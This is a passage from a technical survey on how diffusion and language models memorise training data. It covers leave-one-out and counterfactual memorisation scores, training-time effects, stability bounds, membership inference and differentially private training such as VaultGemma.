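2. The slope of each bump at y is its height there times (x − y)/σ².
3. The slope of the log density is the slope of the density divided by the density. This makes it an average of (x − y)/σ², with each x weighted by its probability given y.

The average minimizes squared error, so the best denoiser returns the average clean image given y. The formula turns this output into the score. With the exact score at every noise level, the sampler would draw images from the true distribution.

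### The exact minimiser

The training loss involves only the n training images x₁ to xₙ, so its minimiser is an average over those images alone.

1. Fix σ and a noisy image y. Any training image could have produced y, and the density with which xᵢ does so is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)).
2. The part of the loss that depends on the output at y is therefore a sum of squared distances from that output to each xᵢ, weighted by these densities.
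3. A weighted sum of squared distances is smallest at the weighted average. The best output is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where wᵢ is the density for xᵢ divided by the sum of all n densities.

Adding Gaussian noise to any training image can produce any noisy image y, so minimising the training loss determines the model's output at every y. Farghly, Rebeschini and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models*, contrast this with supervised learning, where many different models can have the lowest training error.

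Suppose the training set consists of the numbers 0 and 1, and the noisy input is 0.6:

| σ | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 0.3 | 0.248 | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) point out in *Beyond Sample Copying* that the output approaches the mean of the training set at high noise and the nearest training example at low noise. For images, one example dominates even when the noise is considerable. For example, if two training images of 1,024 pixels differ by 0.2 in every pixel and we add noise with σ = 0.5 to the first, the first image's weight is typically about e⁸² times the second's. The noise in each pixel is larger than the difference between the images, but the evidence from all the pixels adds up.

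The exact sampler reverses the noising process, so at each noise level σ its output has the same distribution as training images with that much noise added. When σ reaches zero, it returns each of the n training images with probability 1/n.

The true score has a higher training loss than this minimiser. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the difference equals the average squared distance between the two scores on noisy training data. For data in well-separated clusters, this difference is at least of order d/σ² at low noise, where d is the number of coordinates, unless n is exponentially large in d. The paper also proves that a network needs to grow with n to represent the minimiser, while a smaller network can represent the true score. A small network may therefore be unable to memorise a large data set, but a large one can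 reach a lower training loss by memorising it.

### Deleting one example from a perfect fit

At low noise, the denoiser that minimises the training loss is a nearest-neighbour rule that returns the closest training image instead of a label. Deleting xᵢ from the training set therefore rarely changes its output for a fresh image. But given a lightly noised copy of xᵢ, the denoiser restores xᵢ perfectly if it was in the training set and returns a different image if it wasn't.

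The sampler's output changes in a similar way. With n = 10,000, deleting one photograph moves only 0.01% of the total probability, but it reduces the chance of generating that photograph from 1 in 10,000 to zero.

The exchange identity implies that the gap between test and training loss at low noise is about the average squared distance from a new image to its nearest training image. If the images have thousands of pixels and come from an arbitrary distribution, making this distance small would require an enormous number of training images.

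### Three measures of error

For a generator, "test error" can mean at least three things. The direct counterpart of stability theory's test error is the denoising loss on held-out images. The excess of this loss over the best possible loss, summed over noise levels with suitable weights, also bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the generated distribution is from the true one.

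A second measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares generated images with real ones as groups. It measures how much the means and covariances of features from an image-recognition network differ between the two groups, so a lower value is better.

The third measure is the share of generated images that are copies. In many experiments, an image counts as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

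These measures can disagree completely:

| Generator | Held-out denoising loss | FID against test images | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns random images from a large training set | high | low | 100% |
| Returns pure noise | high | high | 0% |

The first generator has a low FID because its outputs are real images from the true distribution. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) therefore separate novelty (the absence of copies) from fidelity (the match to the true distribution). In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the FID was almost the same against training images as against test images, even after the model had begun to copy. Both sets come from the same distribution and lie close together, so a generator is about equally far from each.

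The copy rule can also miss copies. If a training set contains the same photograph twice, a perfect copy is equally close to its two nearest neighbours, so the rule doesn't count it. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, add that shifting a training image by a few pixels can make tests based on pixel distance fail.

### Leave-one-out scores for generative models

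Van den Burg and Williams measure dependence on single examples directly, by adapting Feldman's memorisation score to models that assign a probability density to each image. For training example i, their score is

log density of xᵢ after training on S − log density of xᵢ after training on S without i

with the densities averaged over the random choices in training. A score of 10 means that including the example makes it about 22,000 times as likely under the model.

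For the exact minimiser of the diffusion loss, this score grows without limit as the noise level σ shrinks. The density of noisy training images is a sum of n bumps, one centred on each training image. If the training image nearest to xᵢ is at distance r, removing the bump at xᵢ lowers the log density at xᵢ by at least r²/(2σ²) − ln n. For the two images above, r² is about 41. With n = 1,000, the score is therefore at least 75 at σ = 0.5 and about 2,040 at σ = 0.1.

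Van den Burg and Williams tested variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator that turns short random codes into images. They split each data set into ten parts and trained a model with each part left out. They did this for ten different splits, which took 100 models. Leaving out one example at a time would have taken at least one model per example. On CIFAR-10 the scores ranged from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. Some of the highest-scoring images looked odd and others ordinary.

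High scores also occurred without a visible gap between training and test loss. On the MNIST digits, a lower learning rate removed the gap, yet one image still had a score of about 80. The model gave it a log density of −178 when trained without it and −97, about average for images of that digit, when trained with it. The average score is essentially the gap in log loss, so one score of 80 among 60,000 images widens the gap by only 0.0013.

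The scores were only weakly related to the results of a nearest-neighbour test, which compared each training image's distance to generated images with its distance to held-out ones. That test depends on which images the model generates, so it can easily miss an example that the model rarely reproduces.

### Training on separate data sets

Kadkhodaie and colleagues replaced the entire training set instead of one example. They trained two networks on sets of face photographs with no images in common, then ran both samplers from the same starting noise. They repeated this for set sizes from 1 to 100,000:

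| Images per network | Generated images |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | near-copies of each network's own training images |
| 1,000 | similar to a training image, with distortions |
| 100,000 | nearly identical across the two networks, and unlike their training images |

With 100,000 training images, denoising error was also the same on training and test images at every noise level. The same pattern appeared with bedroom photographs and with a different network design.

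Comparing models trained on separate sets is a far stronger test than changing one example. With 100 observations of variance 1, replacing one typically moves their mean by 0.014, while replacing all of them moves it by 0.14. If models trained on separate sets nearly match, so do models trained on sets that differ in only one example. Suppose S and S′ differ in one example and a third set is independent of both. If the models from S and S′ each nearly match the model from the third set, they nearly match each other.

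The two networks in this experiment can agree and both be wrong, just as a learner that always returns the same model agrees with itself however bad that model is. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this, and define generalisation here as low dependence on the training set, whatever the remaining error. The experiment also compares typical samples, so it would probably miss a network that reproduces one particular photograph once in 100,000 samples.

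The two networks must share an inductive bias, since their training images alone don't determine how to denoise new ones. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the networks suppress noise by keeping only certain oscillating patterns that follow the contours of the image. The networks came close to the lowest possible error on artificial images for which such patterns are known to be nearly optimal. On artificial images for which the patterns aren't optimal, the networks still partly used them and did worse than the best denoiser.

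### Two training times

Many diffusion networks are large enough to memorise their data, and whether they do depends on how long they train. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 greyscale face photographs (32 by 32 pixels). At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured the FID and the share that copied training images.

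The FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training photographs, or about 310,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and 1.2 million for 4,096. Between the FID minimum and the first copies, the model generates good images without copying. By these figures, with fewer than about 330 photographs, copies would appear before the FID reached its minimum.

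Repetition alone does not explain why the time to memorisation grows with n. In the larger runs, each step used 512 photographs, and a network saw every photograph about 150,000 times before copying began, whatever the value of n. Bonnaire and colleagues also ran training in which every step used all n photographs, so the number of repetitions equalled the number of steps. The time to memorisation still grew in proportion to n.

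The shape of the minimiser gives a better explanation. It combines a smooth part, close to the true score, with a sharp pull towards each training image, and networks tend to learn smooth functions first. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) analysed the sharp part for kernel methods in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*. The pull around one image affects only about 1/n of the training loss, so the time needed to learn it grows in proportion to n.

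The stability bound for gradient descent on convex losses has the same form. With a constant step size, the bound reaches any given level after a number of steps proportional to n, even when each step uses all the data. But the bound doesn't cover neural networks, so it can't predict the factor of 300.

Both times are shorter for larger networks. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, doubling the network's width halved both times, so the ratio between them stayed the same.

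### Early stopping on images and text

Favero and colleagues found the same proportionality in much larger models. They trained networks with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Training and validation loss fell together at first, then separated at a time roughly proportional to n, and copies began to appear. After 262,144 steps, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for smaller ones. Stopping the run on 16,384 images when the losses separated gave an FID of 5.4 and no copies.

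The text experiment used a 165-million-parameter diffusion model that hides characters and learns to fill them in. It trained on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages of 256 characters each. The model again improved on held-out text before it began to reproduce training passages, and the training time before reproduction began was proportional to the number of passages.

They also repeated the experiment with a separate training set of 2,048 faces for each network, and compared the networks' outputs throughout training. The outputs were nearly identical until memorisation began. They then diverged, and each network's outputs moved closer to its own training images.

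Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 faces and compared their outputs, averaging over all pairs. The outputs were most alike well before the held-out loss reached its minimum, then grew less alike while that loss kept falling. The share of copies, by the one-third rule, stayed below 0.1% throughout.

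The denoisers showed the same change. Early in training, the outputs of two networks differed by the same amount on noisy training images as on noisy test images. By the time the held-out loss reached its minimum, the two amounts were clearly different, so the networks were already responding differently to their own training images.

A learner can depend more on its training data and still have lower test loss. Suppose a quantity has mean 1 and variance 1. A learner that always predicts 0 does not depend on its data, and its expected squared error is 2. Predicting the mean of 100 observations lowers the error to 1.01 but makes the prediction depend on every observation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues give a similar account of diffusion models, based on artificial data for which they could compute the true score. In their account, networks first learn coarse structure that would appear in any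 sample, then finer details that depend more on the particular sample but still improve predictions on average.

Stopping at the lowest held-out loss may therefore be too late when the training data are private. Training a second network on separate data reveals the earlier change but requires twice as much data and computation.

### Memorisation without copies

Kaiser and Kollmann compared the denoising error of ImageNet and CIFAR models on training and held-out images, a comparison that doesn't depend on whether the models output copies. The error was larger on held-out images. The relative gap grew with training time and model size, was smaller for larger data sets, and was concentrated at intermediate noise levels.

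One explanation uses training points on a circle and a denoiser with an adjustable error. At high noise, the denoiser returns something close to the mean of all the data, which is equally wrong for training and held-out points. At low noise, the input is already almost clean, and the denoiser's error hides its bias towards training points. At intermediate noise, it pulls inputs towards the nearest training points, which helps only if the correct answer is one of them.

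During generation, predictions also became relatively closer to training images as training continued. Their similarity to held-out images did not fall, so measuring only that similarity would not reveal any harm. Dividing CIFAR-10 into more classes and giving the network each image's class increased the denoising gap, because each class then had fewer training images.

One remedy is to flatten the weights in the minimiser by dividing their exponents by a constant called a temperature (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026, *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*). In the example with training points 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 changes the output at σ = 0.1 from 0.99995 to 0.73. The model then learns to move towards a blend of nearby examples instead of a single one. If the temperature is too high, distant examples contribute and the result no longer looks like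 real data.

### Stability bounds

Farghly and colleagues extended stability theory to diffusion models with a definition they call score stability. Replace training example xᵢ with a fresh example x′ and retrain. The stability constant κ limits the root mean square distance between the two models' scores on noisy versions of x′. They prove that

|√(expected test loss) − √(expected training loss)| ≤ κ

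where both losses are denoising losses, expressed in terms of the score.

By the exchange argument, the original model's expected loss on x′ equals the expected test loss, and the retrained model's equals the expected training loss. Both are mean squared distances from the same target, so by the triangle inequality their square roots differ by at most the root mean square distance between the two models' scores, which is at most κ.

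If the training loss is 1 and κ is 0.1, the test loss is at most 1.21. The difficult part is to show that κ is small.

Farghly and colleagues first prove stability for the exact minimiser within any class of models whose outputs differ by a limited amount. This is compatible with the instability of the perfect fit because they assume that the loss ignores noise below a fixed level a. With enough data, the bumps around neighbouring training examples then overlap, so no single example dominates. They also assume that the data fill a smooth surface of dimension k, and that their density on it stays above some positive constant.

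The bound contains the term a^(−k/2)/n², which grows quickly as a falls. With a = 0.01 and k = 20, the term exceeds 1 until n reaches 10 billion, even without any other constants. Coarser sampling steps can improve the bound because they skip the lowest noise levels, but they also make sampling less accurate.

Their second result covers SGD with clipped gradients and weight decay. As in the earlier theorem for non-convex losses, the step sizes must shrink like 1/t, and the bound grows with the number of steps. A third result removes this growth by using the randomness from the new noise that diffusion training draws for every gradient. It treats that randomness as Gaussian and assumes it acts in every direction that affects the network's output. The bound on κ² is then proportional to the number of parameters divided by n. For Bonnaire and colleagues' network and largest training set, this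 ratio is about 120, so the bound could be useful only if its other factors were very small.

Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, instead bounded the gap using the path that the weights follow during training. One of their bounds uses the size of the gradients and applies when training adds Gaussian noise to each step. Another uses the geometry of the path and covers common optimisers, but includes an information term that is hard to estimate. Both bounds hold with high probability and shrink like 1/√n.

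The complete guarantee also includes a constant that depends on the sampler's step size h. If the data lie within distance 1 of the origin and h = 0.01, this constant contains a factor of about 10⁸⁶. In an experiment with nine clusters of points in four dimensions, the gradient-based quantity correlated with the measured gap but had a larger order of magnitude, even without the theorem's unknown constants. It also tracked the gap well for networks trained on photographs of flowers and butterflies.

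So none of these bounds gives a useful number for a realistic image model. Dupuis and colleagues' measures can still help compare training settings, and Farghly and colleagues' theorem shows which features of training limit sensitivity.

### The limits of the train–test gap

Marion and Wu argue that even a tight bound on the gap would miss much of what matters in a generator. They trained models with 3 million to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Based on earlier research, they expected the distance between generated and real images to fall until memorisation began and then rise. In a representative run, the distance to both training and test images fell, rose and fell again. They have no explanation for this pattern and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet.

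More data delayed memorisation and improved fidelity. Larger models memorised sooner but had better fidelity before memorisation began, so a simple ratio of model size to data size cannot explain the results. Smaller batches and larger learning rates also improved fidelity.

Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that training stops before large diffusion models memorise their data, because the time required to memorise grows with n. They want researchers to study what models learn before that point. The experiments on training time support their view on wholesale copying. But the leave-one-out scores show that a model can depend heavily on one image even when the average gap is close to zero, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that models depended on the training set while held-out loss was still improving. They also cite a 2023 study in which Imagen, a large image generator whose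 developers had reported no overfitting, sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly.

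## Language models: duplicated text, single-pass training and enforced stability

Diffusion models start to copy their training images only after many passes over them. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so their average loss on new text of the same kind is close to their training loss. They can still reproduce some texts word for word, often ones that occur many times in the training data.

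### Training on each text once

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, call a single pass through the data a common choice in large training runs.

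In single-pass training, the model computes its loss on each batch of texts before learning from them. If the texts are independent draws, they are test examples for the model at that moment, so the loss recorded during training is a test loss. Online-to-batch conversion relies on this fact.

The final model's loss on those texts may be lower than the recorded loss. For a lookup table trained on coin-flip labels, the recorded error is one half, the same as the test error, but after the pass the table labels every training example correctly. A single pass therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner is insensitive to its examples. In language models, the gap between the two losses tends to be small because each text affects only one of many updates, and later updates partly erase its effect. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from early in training were harder to detect in the finished model.

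More passes bring back a large gap. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained small models for 60 passes and measured how often their top guess for the next token was right:

| Source of text | Training documents | Validation documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 44.2% | 27.9% | 16.3 points |
| News | 47.6% | 31.1% | 16.5 points |
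| Wikipedia | 66.4% | 49.6% | 16.8 points |

Even a small gap concerns only the loss on text from the same source. Users mostly want correct answers, and the loss can be a poor guide to correctness. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained one language model in two ways on new Wikipedia articles. One version often had a lower loss on science topics, but the other wrote more accurate articles about them.

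The single-pass argument also doesn't apply to fine-tuning a model on a small data set, which usually takes several passes. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured memorisation during fine-tuning by splitting the data in half and training a model on each half. They scored each text by its log-probability under the model trained on it minus its log-probability under the other model. The text is a test example for the other model, so the expected score over all training text equals the test loss minus the training loss. Memorisation of names, addresses and other sensitive details kept growing after the validation loss had reached its minimum, and levelled off only after about ten times as many passes.

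### Counterfactual memorisation

To measure dependence on a single document, Zhang and colleagues adapted Feldman's memorisation score from labels to text. A document's counterfactual memorisation is

average accuracy on it after training with it − average accuracy on it after training without it

where accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. Zhang and colleagues estimated it with the random-subset method that Feldman and Zhang had used for images. They trained 400 models for each source of text, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. For any document, about 100 models had trained on it and 300 had not. Separate groups of 96 models already ranked the documents in nearly the same order.

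The average score is roughly the difference between training and validation accuracy, which is about 0.16 here. Few documents scored much higher. In the news data, 85% never rose above 0.2, but a report written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65 and a recipe 0.58. A website's templated articles about stock options scored about 0.04, because models could learn to predict each one from the others. Some very hard documents also scored low, because even the models that trained on them couldn't predict them.

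As with images, training on memorised documents helped most on near-copies of them. One validation article matched a training article except that its web address began with "http" instead of "https", and including the training article raised accuracy on the validation article by 0.38. Weaker effects often occurred between two reports of the same event. Documents with memorisation scores above 0.4 tended to help less on other text, perhaps because many of them were badly formatted.

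### What deleting one copy misses

Deleting one of two copies of a text may change nothing even though the model has memorised it, as with near-identical photographs. Suppose a model recites a random ten-digit number if it has trained on at least one copy of the text that contains it. It will then recite the number whether it trained on one copy or two.

Training on random subsets helps only when there are few copies. If each model trains on a random quarter of the data, a copy's score is the probability that none of the other copies is in the subset:

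| Copies in the corpus | Leave-one-out score | Score from random quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.004 |

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in real text. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39.

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested the effect directly by creating near-duplicates. They added 100 groups of five records to 1,000 unique question-and-answer records. Each group contained an original record and four copies, each with one token changed in its answer. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 times, each time on a random half of the records.

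| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in loss on a record from training on it | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the record's (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence on a record divided by the second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates scored about a third as high as the unique ones, yet the models reproduced their answers much more closely. The last row can help find such records, because two training examples that have almost the same influence on a record are probably near-copies of each other. The same test revealed near-duplicate photographs in CIFAR-10. Measuring how much a model depends on the information in a group of copies would require deleting the whole group.

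### Assumptions that web text breaks

Duplicates can also make the leave-one-out error misleading. Suppose every text in a corpus occurs exactly twice, and both copies have the same label, chosen by a coin flip. A lookup table has a leave-one-out error of zero, because the other copy of the left-out text has the same label, but its error on newly written text is one half. The leave-one-out theorem still holds, but only for held-out entries from the same list. Shuffling the list makes its entries exchangeable, and the table is right on any held-out entry whose other copy is in the training set. A validation set drawn at random from this corpus would be misleading for the same reason.

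Copies also reduce the number of independent examples. If 10,000 entries consist of 2,000 texts that each appear five times, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence rises from 0.012 to 0.027. A stability bound loosens both because there are fewer independent examples and because replacing one text changes five entries. In Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem, the term 2β becomes 10β and the last term grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

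Web text also changes over time, so old and new text don't have the same distribution. Hayes and colleagues describe how this misled research on detecting training data. Several studies reported high success rates after comparing training texts with texts written after the model's cut-off date. A detector can tell the two groups apart by their dates and topics, even if the model has memorised nothing. When both groups came from the same source, such methods often barely beat guessing.

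Raginsky and Recht object that nobody can verify the i.i.d. assumption, but the problem here is more serious because the assumption is known to be false. The theorems in this form also require a bounded loss, but the log loss grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to the correct token goes to zero.

### Memorised or merely predictable

A common test for memorisation is to give the model the start of a training text and check whether it continues with the exact words that follow. This detects duplicated text, but it also flags text that a model could predict without having seen it, such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000.

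Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter measure than the counterfactual one. A model trained without a given string first gets better at predicting it, as it learns the language, and then gets worse as it overfits to other strings. Their "contextual memorisation" begins only when the loss of a model trained with the string falls below the lowest loss that a model trained without it ever reaches. Suppose that lowest loss is 1.2:

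| Stage of training | Loss with the string | Loss without it | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Late | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Here both scores are relative, so the last one is (1.2 − 0.6)/1.2. Ghosh and colleagues trained models on strings from artificial grammars and found that the measures contradicted each other within the same run. The model memorised frequent strings first when the test was whether it could reproduce them, but it memorised rare strings first by the other two measures, because it could learn much of a frequent string from similar ones. Models had also often memorised some strings before their average test loss reached its minimum, so stopping at the best test loss doesn't prevent memorisation.

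Retraining without each string is impractical for large models. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use only the finished model. They compute the ratio of a continuation's probability after its own opening to its average probability after random openings from the training data. "John Doe" is a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but it is also fairly likely after other openings, so the ratio is low. In the largest models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test labels as memorised did not count as memorised by this ratio. On 50 text pairs for which they did retrain, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation.

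The measures differ on simple cases, as we can see by applying their definitions:

| Text the model can complete | Counterfactual, one copy deleted | Contextual, all exact copies deleted | Ratio to random openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number, one copy | high | high | high |
| Random number, 1,000 copies | near 0 | high | high |
| "John Doe" after the murder sentence | near 0 | near 0 | low |
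| Counting from 500 to 550 | near 0 | near 0 | high |

Counting gets a high ratio because "501, 502" is unlikely after a random opening, although the model can work it out. The contextual measure is right in all four cases, but it would miss the random number if the 1,000 copies differed slightly and only one were deleted.

Duplicated text accounts for much of what language models reproduce from their training data. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on data without duplicates. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the full training data of three open models for passages that matched the models' output. When the prompts were ordinary sentences,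 the longest matching passage averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 when the prompts were the openings of training documents. With no prompt, the models usually copied about as much as they did with document openings, or more. Most of it was duplicated licences, computer code and templates.

### Detecting one training text

Membership inference means determining whether a given text was in a model's training set. It is a direct test of stability, because it can succeed only if including the text changed the model detectably. Hayes and colleagues ran a strong version of the test on language models trained from scratch. They trained over 4,000 models in total, on up to 50 million texts each. For each experiment, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a data set, so each text was in the training set of about half of them. They then compared the target model's loss on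 a text with the losses of the reference models trained with it and those trained without it.

They report the AUC, which is the probability that a random training text gets a higher score than a random text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. After one pass, with 20 training tokens per parameter, the results were:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
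| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The test's performance showed no steady trend with model size when the data grew along with the model, but it improved with size when the data was held fixed. Repeating data also improved it. A model trained twice on half the data had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

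An AUC below 0.7 does not rule out strong memorisation of a few texts. If one training text in 10,000 is perfectly detectable and the others cannot be detected at all, the AUC is 0.50005, practically the same as guessing. Yet in a training set of 7 million texts, 700 would be exposed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models in which the test barely beat chance on average but succeeded almost every time for some patients.

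Detecting that a text was in the training data is also much easier than extracting it from the model. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. Extracting even the most exposed of these with 90% probability would take about 230,000 attempts, with the model given the text's first 50 tokens.

Early stopping can also miss memorisation, because it relies on the average validation loss. In one experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict a number that a hidden rule computed from each job applicant's file. When the rule was simple, the models learned it and memorised almost nothing, but when it was too complicated to learn, they memorised which number went with each applicant's name. Some of this memorisation had already happened when the validation loss was lowest.

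### Differential privacy

Instead of measuring sensitivity after training, one can limit it in advance. A randomised learner is differentially private at level (ε, δ) if, for any two training sets that differ in one example and any set of possible models,

probability of the set after training on one ≤ e^ε × its probability after training on the other + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each step of stochastic gradient descent:

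1. Compute the gradient of each example in a random batch separately.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C, so that one example changes the sum by at most C.
3. Add random Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, divide by the batch size and take the step.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that this imposes a limit on sensitivity instead of deriving a tight one for the training procedure. Clipping alone is not enough because later steps can enlarge a small difference between two runs when the loss isn't convex. Adding noise makes both runs similarly likely to produce the same weights, and later steps on shared examples cannot make the runs easier to tell apart.

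Differential privacy implies uniform stability. Suppose the loss is between 0 and 1 and two training sets differ in one example. Let p and q be the expected losses on the same test example after training on each set. We ignore δ.

1. No outcome is more than e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other, so p ≤ e^ε × q.
2. The same applies to 1 minus the loss, so 1 − q ≤ e^ε × (1 − p).
3. The difference p − q is largest when both are equalities. Then q = 1/(e^ε + 1) and p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1), so p − q = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

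| ε | Largest change in expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.999 |

At ε = 2, one example could still raise the expected loss on some input from 0.12 to 0.88, so the guarantee is nearly useless as a bound on the generalisation gap.

The differential privacy guarantee is much stronger for rare events because it limits the ratio of two probabilities. If a model trained without a text would produce a particular secret with probability 1 in a billion, a model trained with the text at ε = 2 produces it with probability at most about 7.4 in a billion, plus δ.

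### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

The guarantee counts each copy of a sequence separately, and the training data could include a document up to seven times. For seven copies, the general rule multiplies ε by seven, to 14. The limit on the ratio then rises from 7.4 to 1.2 million, and a secret's probability could rise from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 800. Information about one person can also be spread over many different sequences.

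Private training needs very large batches. VaultGemma's noise has a standard deviation of 0.614C in each of about a billion coordinates. After division by the average batch size of 518,000 sequences, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04C. With a batch of 1,000, it would be about 19C, far longer than the average gradient, whose length cannot exceed C. The VaultGemma report's figures for batch size, steps and data also imply that training used each sequence about four times on average, rather than once.

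Google tested about a million training samples by giving the model 50 tokens and checking the next 50, and found no memorised text, even approximately. The earlier Gemma models all had detectable rates. The cost was lower accuracy:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
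| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Privacy explains only part of the difference from Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used the data and design of the older Gemma 2. In Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say the model is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. They also say it essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply facts that occur in many.

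The large drop in general knowledge is what the long-tail theory would predict for a stable learner. Ramesh and colleagues found another problem when they fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles about recent AI topics. Without privacy, 37.7% of the claims it then wrote were correct. At ε = 8 the figure was 31.6%, slightly below the 32.9% of the model before fine-tuning. The private models made false statements in place of facts they had failed to learn. A fact had to occur several times before a private model learned it, and at stricter privacy levels even the highest frequencies in the experiment weren't enough.

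Ustaomeroglu and colleagues likewise found that differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. They instead penalised a model only on tokens to which it gave much higher probability than a second model trained on other data did. This reduced memorisation almost to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of accuracy. Unlike differential privacy, the method has no worst-case guarantee, because the penalty discourages large differences between the models but doesn't rule them out.

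Google's follow-up has been on fine-tuning. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies that train models on their own data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), from November, still uses VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model. The audit inserts each test text into the fine-tuning data 1, 10 or 50 times and trains at several privacy levels, including ε = 5. If each copy counts as a separate example, the general rule raises ε from 5 to 250 for 50 copies. That is too large for a meaningful guarantee, so only measurement can show whether the model has memorised the texts.
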